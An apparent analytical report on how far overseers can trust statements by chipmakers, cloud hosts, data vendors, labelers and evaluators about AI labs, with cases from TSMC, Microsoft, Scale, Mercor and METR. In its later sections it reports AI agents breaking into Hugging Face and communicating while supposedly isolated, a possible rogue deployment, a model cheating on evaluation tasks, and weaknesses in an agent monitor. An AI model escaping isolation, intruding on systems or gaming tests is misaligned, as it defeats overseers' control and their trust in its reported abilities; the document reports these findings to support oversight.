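TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to its customers' designs, including Nvidia's, faced a similar situation in October 2024 and handled it very differently. US rules had stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. But TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made.

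TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC informed the US Commerce Department, as Reuters reported that month. TSMC also stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip in the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei. In November the US government ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it placed Sophgo on its trade blacklist.

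TSMC had much more information than Nvidia did. It held the design files for everything it made for Sophgo, and before the ban it had manufactured an earlier Ascend processor for Huawei, so its engineers might have noticed a resemblance. It's hard to say whether they should have. TSMC could have compared the designs even though its place in the supply chain limits what it can see of a chip's final use, as it told investors in its annual report the following April.

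The delay had serious consequences. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions involved.

Reporting the chip gave investigators a case against TSMC, but it was probably still the company's least damaging option. TechInsights already knew about the chip and was going to publish, so TSMC could have kept the secret for a few weeks at most, and US officials treat a voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty. An overseer shouldn't conclude from this report that TSMC would have reported a problem that nobody else had found.

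The report was reliable mainly because it concerned a physical object, and anyone with the right equipment could open another Ascend 910B and check. By contrast, TSMC's public assurance that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020 was true only of direct sales. It gave no useful information about chips that reached Huawei through another customer, just as Nvidia's sales figures gave little information about what happened to a server after Super Micro sold it.

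### Microsoft's warning about DeepSeek

In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people taking large amounts of data out of OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, and Microsoft warned OpenAI. The public learned of the warning in late January 2025, when Bloomberg reported it, citing unnamed sources.

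The worry was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This can save a lot of work, but OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' answers to build a competitor.

OpenAI's API ran on Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft was well placed to see unusual traffic and the accounts behind it. It was less able to tell who was using those accounts, since accounts can be false or belong to a reseller, and it could not see what happened to the answers afterwards. The heavy extraction of data described in the warning was therefore an observation, while the link to DeepSeek was an inference, and an overseer should give the observation much more weight.

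Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so it had good reason to protect OpenAI's models from copying. This made its private warning more believable, because a false alarm would have wasted the time of a company it wanted to succeed. OpenAI could also check the warning against its own logs. The leak in January deserves more suspicion. DeepSeek had just released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors were asking whether American companies were spending far too much. A story that DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI's work was convenient for OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's own behaviour was mixed, since it added R1 to its cloud catalogue the same week.

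Information released since then supports part of the warning. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation, and in February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still finding ways around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and has not published the underlying logs. In material accompanying their September 2025 *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek's researchers said that they had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers, although the web pages they used contained some. It is quite possible that people at DeepSeek extracted data but that it contributed little to R1.

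Microsoft's warning is the clearest example here of a host finding something on its own, but Microsoft was protecting a service in which it had a large stake. There is little reason to expect a host to be as vigilant when its customer is responsible for the misconduct and the host would lose business by stopping it.

### Microsoft's inquiry into Israeli military use

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military are a better test of that situation, although the customer was not an AI lab. In May 2025, after employee protests and press reports, Microsoft said internal and external reviews had found "no evidence to date" that its cloud and AI services had helped to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

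On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Much of the material was stored in the Netherlands. Nine days later Microsoft announced an inquiry and brought in the law firm Covington & Burling.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. The company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it had switched off some services to a unit of the ministry. Smith said investigators had not opened any of the customer's content and had used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages.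 He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

This inquiry shows that a host's ordinary records can reveal a lot about what its customers do, though hosts often say they cannot know. Microsoft could see that a military customer was storing an unusual amount of data in the Netherlands without listening to any phone calls. But a terabyte of intercepted calls looks the same on a bill as a terabyte of payroll files, so Microsoft needed the Guardian's sources to learn that the data might include intercepted calls.

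Microsoft probably had much of the relevant information in its files in May, when it reported finding no evidence. The May statement was about harming people in Gaza and the second was about surveillance, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader who took the first to mean that nothing was wrong would have been badly misled. The Guardian also reported in August that senior executives worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew. As in the Taiwanese case against Nvidia's manager, head office may have been relying on people who had reasons to withhold information.

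The September statement went against Microsoft's interest, since it lost the company some business and implied that its first review had missed something important. But Microsoft made it after weeks of protests and a detailed newspaper report, when continuing to deny everything might have hurt the company more.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI alone could have given a complete account of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face could tell from its logs that someone had entered its systems, when they did so and what they reached, but not necessarily that the intruder was an AI model in the middle of a test. OpenAI had the test records and could identify the agents involved, but it needed Hugging Face to establish what damage they had done.

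OpenAI's admission that its agents broke in is very credible, because the company made it publicly that July, plainly against its own interest, and Hugging Face could contradict any inaccuracy. The admission doesn't show that a host would have exposed the lab unaided. To judge that, an overseer should ask each company when it first noticed the intrusion, when it told the other, and what evidence it had at the time. If Hugging Face raised the alarm and identified OpenAI, this would be a strong example of a supplier revealing a lab's failure, but if OpenAI detected its agents' activity first, the credit belongs to the lab's monitoring.

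### What separates the statements that held up

| Statement | What the supplier could check | What prompted it | How it held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: no evidence of diversion (2025) | Its first buyers, and little beyond them | Reporters' questions | Badly, on any broad reading |
| TSMC: our chip is in a Huawei product (2024) | The chip and its own design files | An outside firm's discovery | Well |
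| Microsoft: suspected extraction by people linked to DeepSeek (2024) | Traffic and accounts on its cloud | Its own security research | Extraction plausible; link to DeepSeek partly supported |
| Microsoft: no evidence of harm in Gaza (May 2025) | Its business records, but not customers' content | Protests and press reports | Too narrow to be reassuring |
| Microsoft: evidence supports parts of the Guardian's report (September 2025) | The same kinds of record | A specific allegation | Well |

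The statements that proved accurate described something specific the supplier had found, such as a chip or a customer's use of storage. In the two that misled people, the speaker reported finding no evidence in places they could barely see.

Whether someone could check a supplier's statement seems to have mattered more to its reliability than what the supplier risked by making it. Microsoft risked almost nothing by privately warning OpenAI, but the warning was probably accurate, at least about the extraction, because OpenAI could check it against its own logs. TSMC risked a large fine, but misleading the Commerce Department about the chip would have been foolish because TechInsights had it in its laboratory.

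Outsiders made the discovery in both of the cases that held up best. TechInsights opened the processor, and the Guardian's sources explained what was on the servers. The suppliers then added facts that the outsiders could not have obtained, including which customer had ordered the chip and which services the ministry was using. On this record, chipmakers and hosts are much better at confirming a specific lead than at volunteering one. If an overseer asks Microsoft whether a customer is misusing its cloud, the answer will probably be reassuring. It would be more useful to ask how much storage that customer rented in the Netherlands in each of the past 24 months, because Microsoft has those figures on file.

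Five statements are too few for a precise estimate of anyone's reliability, and they are not a fair sample. They are well known because something dramatic came out afterwards, while accurate denials rarely make the news. A host that noticed a lab's misconduct and told nobody would not appear in the table either.

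## Check the track record of data vendors

Data vendors have almost no record of speaking up about labs. No vendor is publicly known to have reported a customer to a regulator, though one could have done so confidentially. Most of what outsiders have learned through vendors came from careless file sharing, a hack, and workers who talked to journalists. Vendors' chief executives sometimes talk about labs in interviews, but the best-known claim was about how many chips a Chinese lab had, which a data vendor is in a poor position to know.

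### What Meta's stake cost Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, then one of the largest data vendors. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board.

Reuters reported within days that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year, equal to nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue. Labs often show a vendor their prototypes and unpublished data, and Reuters' sources said that rivals feared Meta would learn their plans this way. Google's reported decision was about that risk. Scale said it would protect customers' information, and there is no public evidence that it passed any to Meta.

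OpenAI left too, but its departure is weaker evidence of the same fear because it said it had begun winding down its work with Scale months before Meta's investment. It confirmed the phase-out a few days after its finance chief had suggested the two companies would keep working together. In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff.

Scale survived, and Heath (2026) reports in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* that 2025 was its best year ever for revenue and that it reached an annual run rate of a billion dollars, meaning its recent revenue would total that much over a full year. Those figures don't show how much of the revenue now comes from Meta, so an overseer can't use them to tell whether Scale won back the trust of Meta's rivals.

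Still, a large customer was apparently ready to leave over a suspicion. A vendor that volunteered one lab's plans to a regulator could expect its other customers to react similarly, and they could take their next orders to Surge AI or Mercor. This risk probably explains much of the vendors' silence.

### Scale's open documents

Later that June, Business Insider reported that Scale had been running projects for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters read thousands of pages across 85 documents, some of which anyone could edit. Several were instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. They described weaknesses in Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, and how Google had used OpenAI's ChatGPT to improve it. Other files covered an xAI project to make its model better at conversation and Meta's examples of good and bad speech for a voice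 product.

Scale said that it was investigating and had stopped staff from sharing documents publicly. It did not call the documents fakes.

This is good evidence by the standards of the field. Scale and the labs wrote the documents for their own work, so they had little reason to put anything false in them. But the documents were mostly about making chatbots more pleasant and accurate, so an overseer worried about dangerous abilities would have learned little from them. They also included spreadsheets that exposed workers' names and private email addresses through no fault of the workers, some of whom Scale suspected of cheating.

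Information can also move from one vendor to another. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and a former employee whom Mercor had hired, alleging that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents about Scale's customers. Mercor said it had not used them. If Scale is right, a lab that left Scale to keep its plans from Meta could have had some of them taken to its next vendor.

### The Mercor breach

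In spring 2026, Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach that may have exposed company and user data (Fortune, 2026).

The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free, widely used package that connects applications to AI models. On 24 March someone who had taken over a maintainer's account published two malicious versions of it. LiteLLM's developers thought the attack had probably started with Trivy, a security scanner they used when preparing releases. TechInformed quotes Mercor describing itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. A lab with excellent security could still have been at risk, because the attack came through its supplier's suppliers.

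#### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor confirmed the incident, its connection to LiteLLM, and an investigation with outside forensic experts. It also said it had contained the problem. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed much more. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Lapsus$ said it had obtained hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and a Mercor spokesperson did not immediately respond to questions about the claim. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* lists what the group put up for auction:

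| Material the attackers claimed to have | Size |
|---|---|
| Stored files, including video interviews and identity documents | 3 TB |
| Source code | 939 GB |
| User database with résumés and personal data | 211 GB |

Someone auctioning stolen data has a reason to exaggerate what they have. If the list is accurate, more than three-quarters of the data consisted of files about people, most of them presumably Mercor's experts and applicants. The list has no separate entry for the labs' projects, though the stored files or the code could include project files.

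Fortune described the exposure of customers' datasets and secret projects as an unconfirmed report circulating online. Two days later, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) described the labs' training methods as exposed. An overseer should prefer Fortune's wording because Mercor's public statements did not confirm that any lab's methods had leaked.

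#### How the labs reacted

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web. Meta's decision is some evidence that it had sensitive material at Mercor, because a lab would not readily interrupt its supply of training data. It is much weaker evidence that hackers took the material, because a careful customer would also stop work if it couldn't tell whether they had. Meta was probably in that position in the first week of April.

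A breach at Mercor worried three rival labs because Mercor worked for all of them. A contract can forbid a vendor to show Anthropic's tasks to Meta, and the vendor's managers can keep the project teams apart, but neither helps much against a thief with access to the vendor's underlying systems. Labs could reduce this risk by requiring separate storage for each customer, or by keeping the tasks on their own machines and letting the vendor's workers log in. Both cost money and slow down the work.

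The public learned almost nothing reliable about the labs, and a class action followed over harm to more than 40,000 people.

### Wang's claim about DeepSeek's chips

On 23 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, CNBC interviewed Wang, who was still running Scale. According to GoTranscript's transcript, he said, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." He added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because US export controls banned their sale to China.

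Wang had no good way of counting DeepSeek's chips. Scale supplied data and testing, so it would not have seen anyone's chip purchases. DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, so even an American cloud host would have had no billing records to check. Wang's phrase "My understanding is" suggests that he was repeating something he had heard, and he named no source.

He also had several reasons to like the story. Two days earlier, Scale had run a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post saying that America must win the "AI war", and it had sent the Trump administration a letter recommending policies. Scale sold services to the US military and to American labs. If DeepSeek had caught up with few chips and little money, investors might ask why American labs were spending so much, including on Scale's data. A secret stock of banned chips would have made DeepSeek's success less embarrassing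 for those labs and suggested that China was a more serious rival.

This doesn't mean Wang was lying, but someone in his position who was repeating industry talk would have said much the same thing whether DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s or 50,000, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

#### Where the number probably came from

The research firm SemiAnalysis had said since late 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips. Besides the H100, that generation includes two versions made for China, the H800 and the H20. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, while the H20 calculates much more slowly. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that Wang may have misunderstood and counted every Hopper chip as an H100.

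A week after the interview, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, gave SemiAnalysis's own estimate of around 50,000 Hopper chips and warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by a Washington think tank, sets out the firm's breakdown:

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek and its parent company | Could Nvidia lawfully sell it to China? |
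|---|---|---|
| H100 | At least 10,000 | No |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, when Wang spoke |

On these figures, Wang overstated the number of H100s by up to a factor of five. The difference matters for policy because if all 50,000 chips were H100s, smugglers would have had to supply all of them, whereas SemiAnalysis's estimate implies that Nvidia could lawfully have sold DeepSeek about four-fifths of them. SemiAnalysis's estimate is also weak, since it relies on anonymous industry sources. It is better than Wang's mainly because it gives separate figures for each type of chip, which other people can check.

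#### What later evidence shows

DeepSeek says that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, with 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published a letter quoting the same figure from Nvidia's internal records. This may not be independent confirmation from a supplier. Although Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek to train efficiently, Nvidia's staff may have copied the figure, which DeepSeek had published in December 2024.

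The figure wouldn't settle Wang's claim even if Nvidia had measured it independently. Fifty thousand chips could have supplied 2.788 million chip-hours in about 56 hours, so the training run is compatible with DeepSeek owning 50,000 chips or only a few thousand.

CSIS found good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, because many of its techniques are ideal for chips that exchange data slowly. This doesn't rule out that it also had H100s. Saying so would mean admitting to an export violation, so DeepSeek's silence is no better evidence than Wang's claim. Its early accounts were also incomplete. CTV News reported that in September 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older chip that US rules had also barred from China.

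US officials have sided with Wang, at least in part. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* carries a June 2025 Reuters interview in which an unnamed official said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official gave no number, so this supports the claim that DeepSeek had banned chips but not the figure of 50,000.

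The evidence about newer models is stronger. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), another official alleged that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. In November 2026, Will DePue tested that kind of allegation using only the models' published weights. He recovered traces of the weights' random starting values, then searched for the hardware settings that would reproduce them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies matched Blackwell, while the companies' earlier models matched Hopper. DePue confirmed the match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on real Blackwell chips. The method identifies the hardware that generated the starting values,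 which makes it likely, though not certain, that the models were trained on the same hardware.

DePue's work makes it more plausible that DeepSeek obtains banned chips, but it doesn't show how many H100s the company had in January 2025. Wang was probably right that DeepSeek had banned chips, though nobody has produced good evidence for his number.

#### The part of the interview that held up

Wang also told CNBC that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that Scale had helped create and had released that day. Scale had measured this, and others could run their own tests because DeepSeek had published R1's weights. CSIS later judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to o1 and its contemporaries.

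Wang talked freely about DeepSeek but became much vaguer when the interviewer asked him to rank the American models. He said that OpenAI's were very good at reasoning, that Anthropic's might be really good at code, and that a clear ranking was hard. That may have been his honest view, but it was also convenient for him. In his next answer, he named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the labs Scale worked with.

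### Workers as sources

Data labelers see the instructions a lab writes for them, and many are freelancers with little legal protection if they talk. Two cases show how much labelers can reveal and what a lab will confirm afterwards.

#### The Kenyan workers behind OpenAI's filter

In January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had paid Sama, an outsourcing company, for workers in Kenya to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to detect such material, including in ChatGPT's answers. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. TIME found from Sama's internal documents and payslips that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

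OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the filter and said the work was necessary to keep harmful material out of its products. The public therefore learned about this safeguard, and how people had built it, from the workers who read the material.

TIME also found that Sama had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot project in early 2022. According to a billing document, Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images, including some it had put in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never meant Sama to collect such images and blamed a miscommunication. It also said it could not confirm what the files contained because it had not opened them. Both companies agreed that the pilot had taken place and gone wrong but disagreed about OpenAI's instructions, so an overseer should treat the pilot as established but not assume which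 company was to blame.

#### Google's raters and the "skip" button

Google used contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, to rate Gemini's answers for qualities such as truthfulness. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that the contractors could no longer skip a question because they lacked the expertise it required, for example in medicine or coding. Instead, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the subject.

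This small leak bears on a safety question. If a rater with no medical training marked Gemini's fluent but wrong answer about the dose of a heart drug as accurate, and Google relied on that rating, Google could overestimate how safely Gemini gives medical advice. TechCrunch had seen the old and new instructions, so its report didn't depend on one contractor's memory.

After publication, Google said that raters judge style and format as well as content, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but are useful in aggregate. Google did not deny the change, so TechCrunch very likely described the instructions correctly. But the leak did not show that Gemini became less accurate. Google might have discarded ratings that came with a note, or sent the same questions to doctors, and a contractor wouldn't necessarily have known.

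A week later TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic's contractors were also comparing Gemini's answers with those of Anthropic's Claude, and that some had noticed Claude refusing unsafe requests more strictly than Gemini. Google confirmed the comparisons but denied training Gemini on Claude's answers, a denial the contractors had no way to check.

### Public value and harm

Both workers made narrow disclosures that revealed a practice. Journalists supported the disclosures with documents, and the labs confirmed the main facts without losing anything very valuable to a competitor. The Mercor theft was much larger, but its best-supported result is that many people are worried about their identity documents. An overseer has little reason to search stolen archives, and buying or requesting one would encourage more theft.

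Narrow disclosures can still hurt the people who make them, and their colleagues. Sama ended its work for OpenAI eight months early, shortly after TIME published an investigation into its moderation work for Facebook. Some employees told TIME that the bad publicity was the reason, while Sama cited the image project. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs, so the reporting may have hurt people it was meant to help. A freelancer is also easy to identify if only 20 people received a set of instructions, and a journalist or official who quotes an odd phrase from those instructions may reveal the source.

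Labs also have some secrets that deserve protection. If the questions in a safety test leak, models may learn the answers during training, and the test will no longer show what they can do unaided. A rubric for refusing questions about biological weapons may have to describe what a dangerous answer contains. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for an instruction like the one about skipping, because disclosing it would embarrass Google without helping anyone cause harm.

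An overseer who receives a rubric can often report what it rewards and when the lab introduced it, without publishing the questions or naming the people who wrote them. The lab can then confirm or dispute a specific practice, as OpenAI and Google did.

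## Check the track record of evaluation contractors

Evaluation contractors publish far more about labs than data vendors do. METR's reports are especially useful for judging a track record because they usually open with a note on what the lab could change or block. An overseer can then compare what each report revealed with the terms it was published under. Those terms varied widely in 2026, even between reports on the same lab published weeks apart.

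### Four labs in one report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and described how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected that to change considerably within months.

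None of the four labs could veto the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits in response. Under earlier arrangements, METR had needed the labs' approval to publish some of its evaluations.

The labs still had a lot of control over what went into the report. Each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to the conclusions. A lab could also leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth lab had joined, disliked what METR found and left, readers would not know. An overseer therefore can't infer anything from a lab's absence, and the report covers only labs that were willing to stay.

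METR disclosed how its need for good relations with the labs affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons is reasonable for a report about the industry, but it makes the report nearly useless to a regulator deciding which of the four labs to inspect first.

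### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA that gave OpenAI approval over the text. METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time, then estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours.

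The model cheated too often for the measurement to work. It exploited flaws in the tests or used methods the tasks did not allow, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
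| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, so quoting "11 hours" or "270 hours" alone misuses the evaluation. Despite the restrictive terms, METR published an embarrassing fact about OpenAI's product and admitted that its own test had failed.

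METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. An overseer should give the conclusion less weight than one based on METR's own measurements, because OpenAI would have known which scores it was sharing and why.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed the model's misbehaviour and told METR about it, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. This is limited reassurance, because a lab that catches obvious misbehaviour may still miss misbehaviour that is better hidden. METR made a similar point about later models, warning that if they appeared better behaved, they might just have learned to avoid detection. It said that a traditional evaluation before release could not settle this, because doing so requires deep access to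 a lab's internal systems.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got much deeper access in its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

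The team worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team was not unanimous.

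The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the fall: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, and Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

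METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight. If a researcher can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day but then waits a week for chips to run it, the company hasn't become much faster.

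#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report and did so extensively. METR published a table of the important evidence it had seen and whether it could discuss each item. The evidence it had to leave out included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters most. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A legislator deciding how quickly to act would care more about that finding than about the exact rate of acceleration so far. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding. He suggests that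 Congress subpoena the full report.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the withheld details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. This is plausible, since competitors would want evidence about what speeds up AI research, but a lab that wanted to hide awkward evidence could give the same reason.

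The headline estimate was also not clearly against Anthropic's interest. Anthropic sold shares to the public two weeks later, and many investors would welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast as before. A finding of rapid progress also helps METR argue for more outside assessment. The estimate deserves weight mainly because METR saw the internal data, published a wide range and explained how the estimate could be wrong.

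METR also disclosed that Anthropic had withdrawn part of the study midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The two had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety work and making its models more capable. There may be an innocent explanation, but an overseer should treat the question as unanswered and worth asking Anthropic directly.

### When METR contradicted its host

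METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a better test of whether METR will criticise a lab that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and said the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

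The August risk report led to a more specific disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just under 2 and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

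METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been literally true, but readers would naturally have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well below the threshold.

The line mattered because Anthropic had an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and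 its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing therefore supports METR's concern, but Anthropic did not concede in it that the August report was wrong.

Without METR, the public would probably not have known that the two versions differed. METR also took some risk by pointing this out, since it needs Anthropic's cooperation for its next study. But the contradiction was fairly mild, because METR accepted the conclusion about catastrophic risk. Nobody outside the labs has yet seen what happens when an evaluator wants to publish that a lab's best model is too dangerous to use.

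METR has also published unwelcome findings about OpenAI. Its August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this, so an overseer should treat the weaknesses as established and the repairs as OpenAI's claim.

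### Why it matters that METR can mention redactions

METR's terms with Anthropic did not improve steadily. On 1 September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR drafted and Anthropic could edit. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic had announced better terms five days earlier, but METR had agreed to do the review before that announcement. On 9 November, four days after the study of Anthropic's research, METR (2026) published a summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic could again edit.

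| METR's work in 2026 | The lab's power over publication | What METR disclosed about changes |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four labs | Each could redact its own information or leave silently | Only redactions it judged highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the text | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 summaries | Anthropic could review and edit | METR signed off on the final text |
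| Review on misalignment, October | Anthropic could veto or redact | No redactions; minor changes, mostly to wording |
| Study of Anthropic's research | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence redacted |

A report with few redactions isn't necessarily more trustworthy than one with many. A lab with a veto can block every bad report, so the ones it lets through may need few redactions. The November study had many redactions, but METR could tell readers about them.

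Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluators carry out 100 reviews and make a serious finding in 20. The labs remove the finding from 10 of those 20 reports. In 24 of the other 80, the labs remove important evidence for honest commercial reasons. If the evaluators may not mention redactions, readers see 90 reports without a serious finding and can't tell which 10 of them (11%) had one removed.

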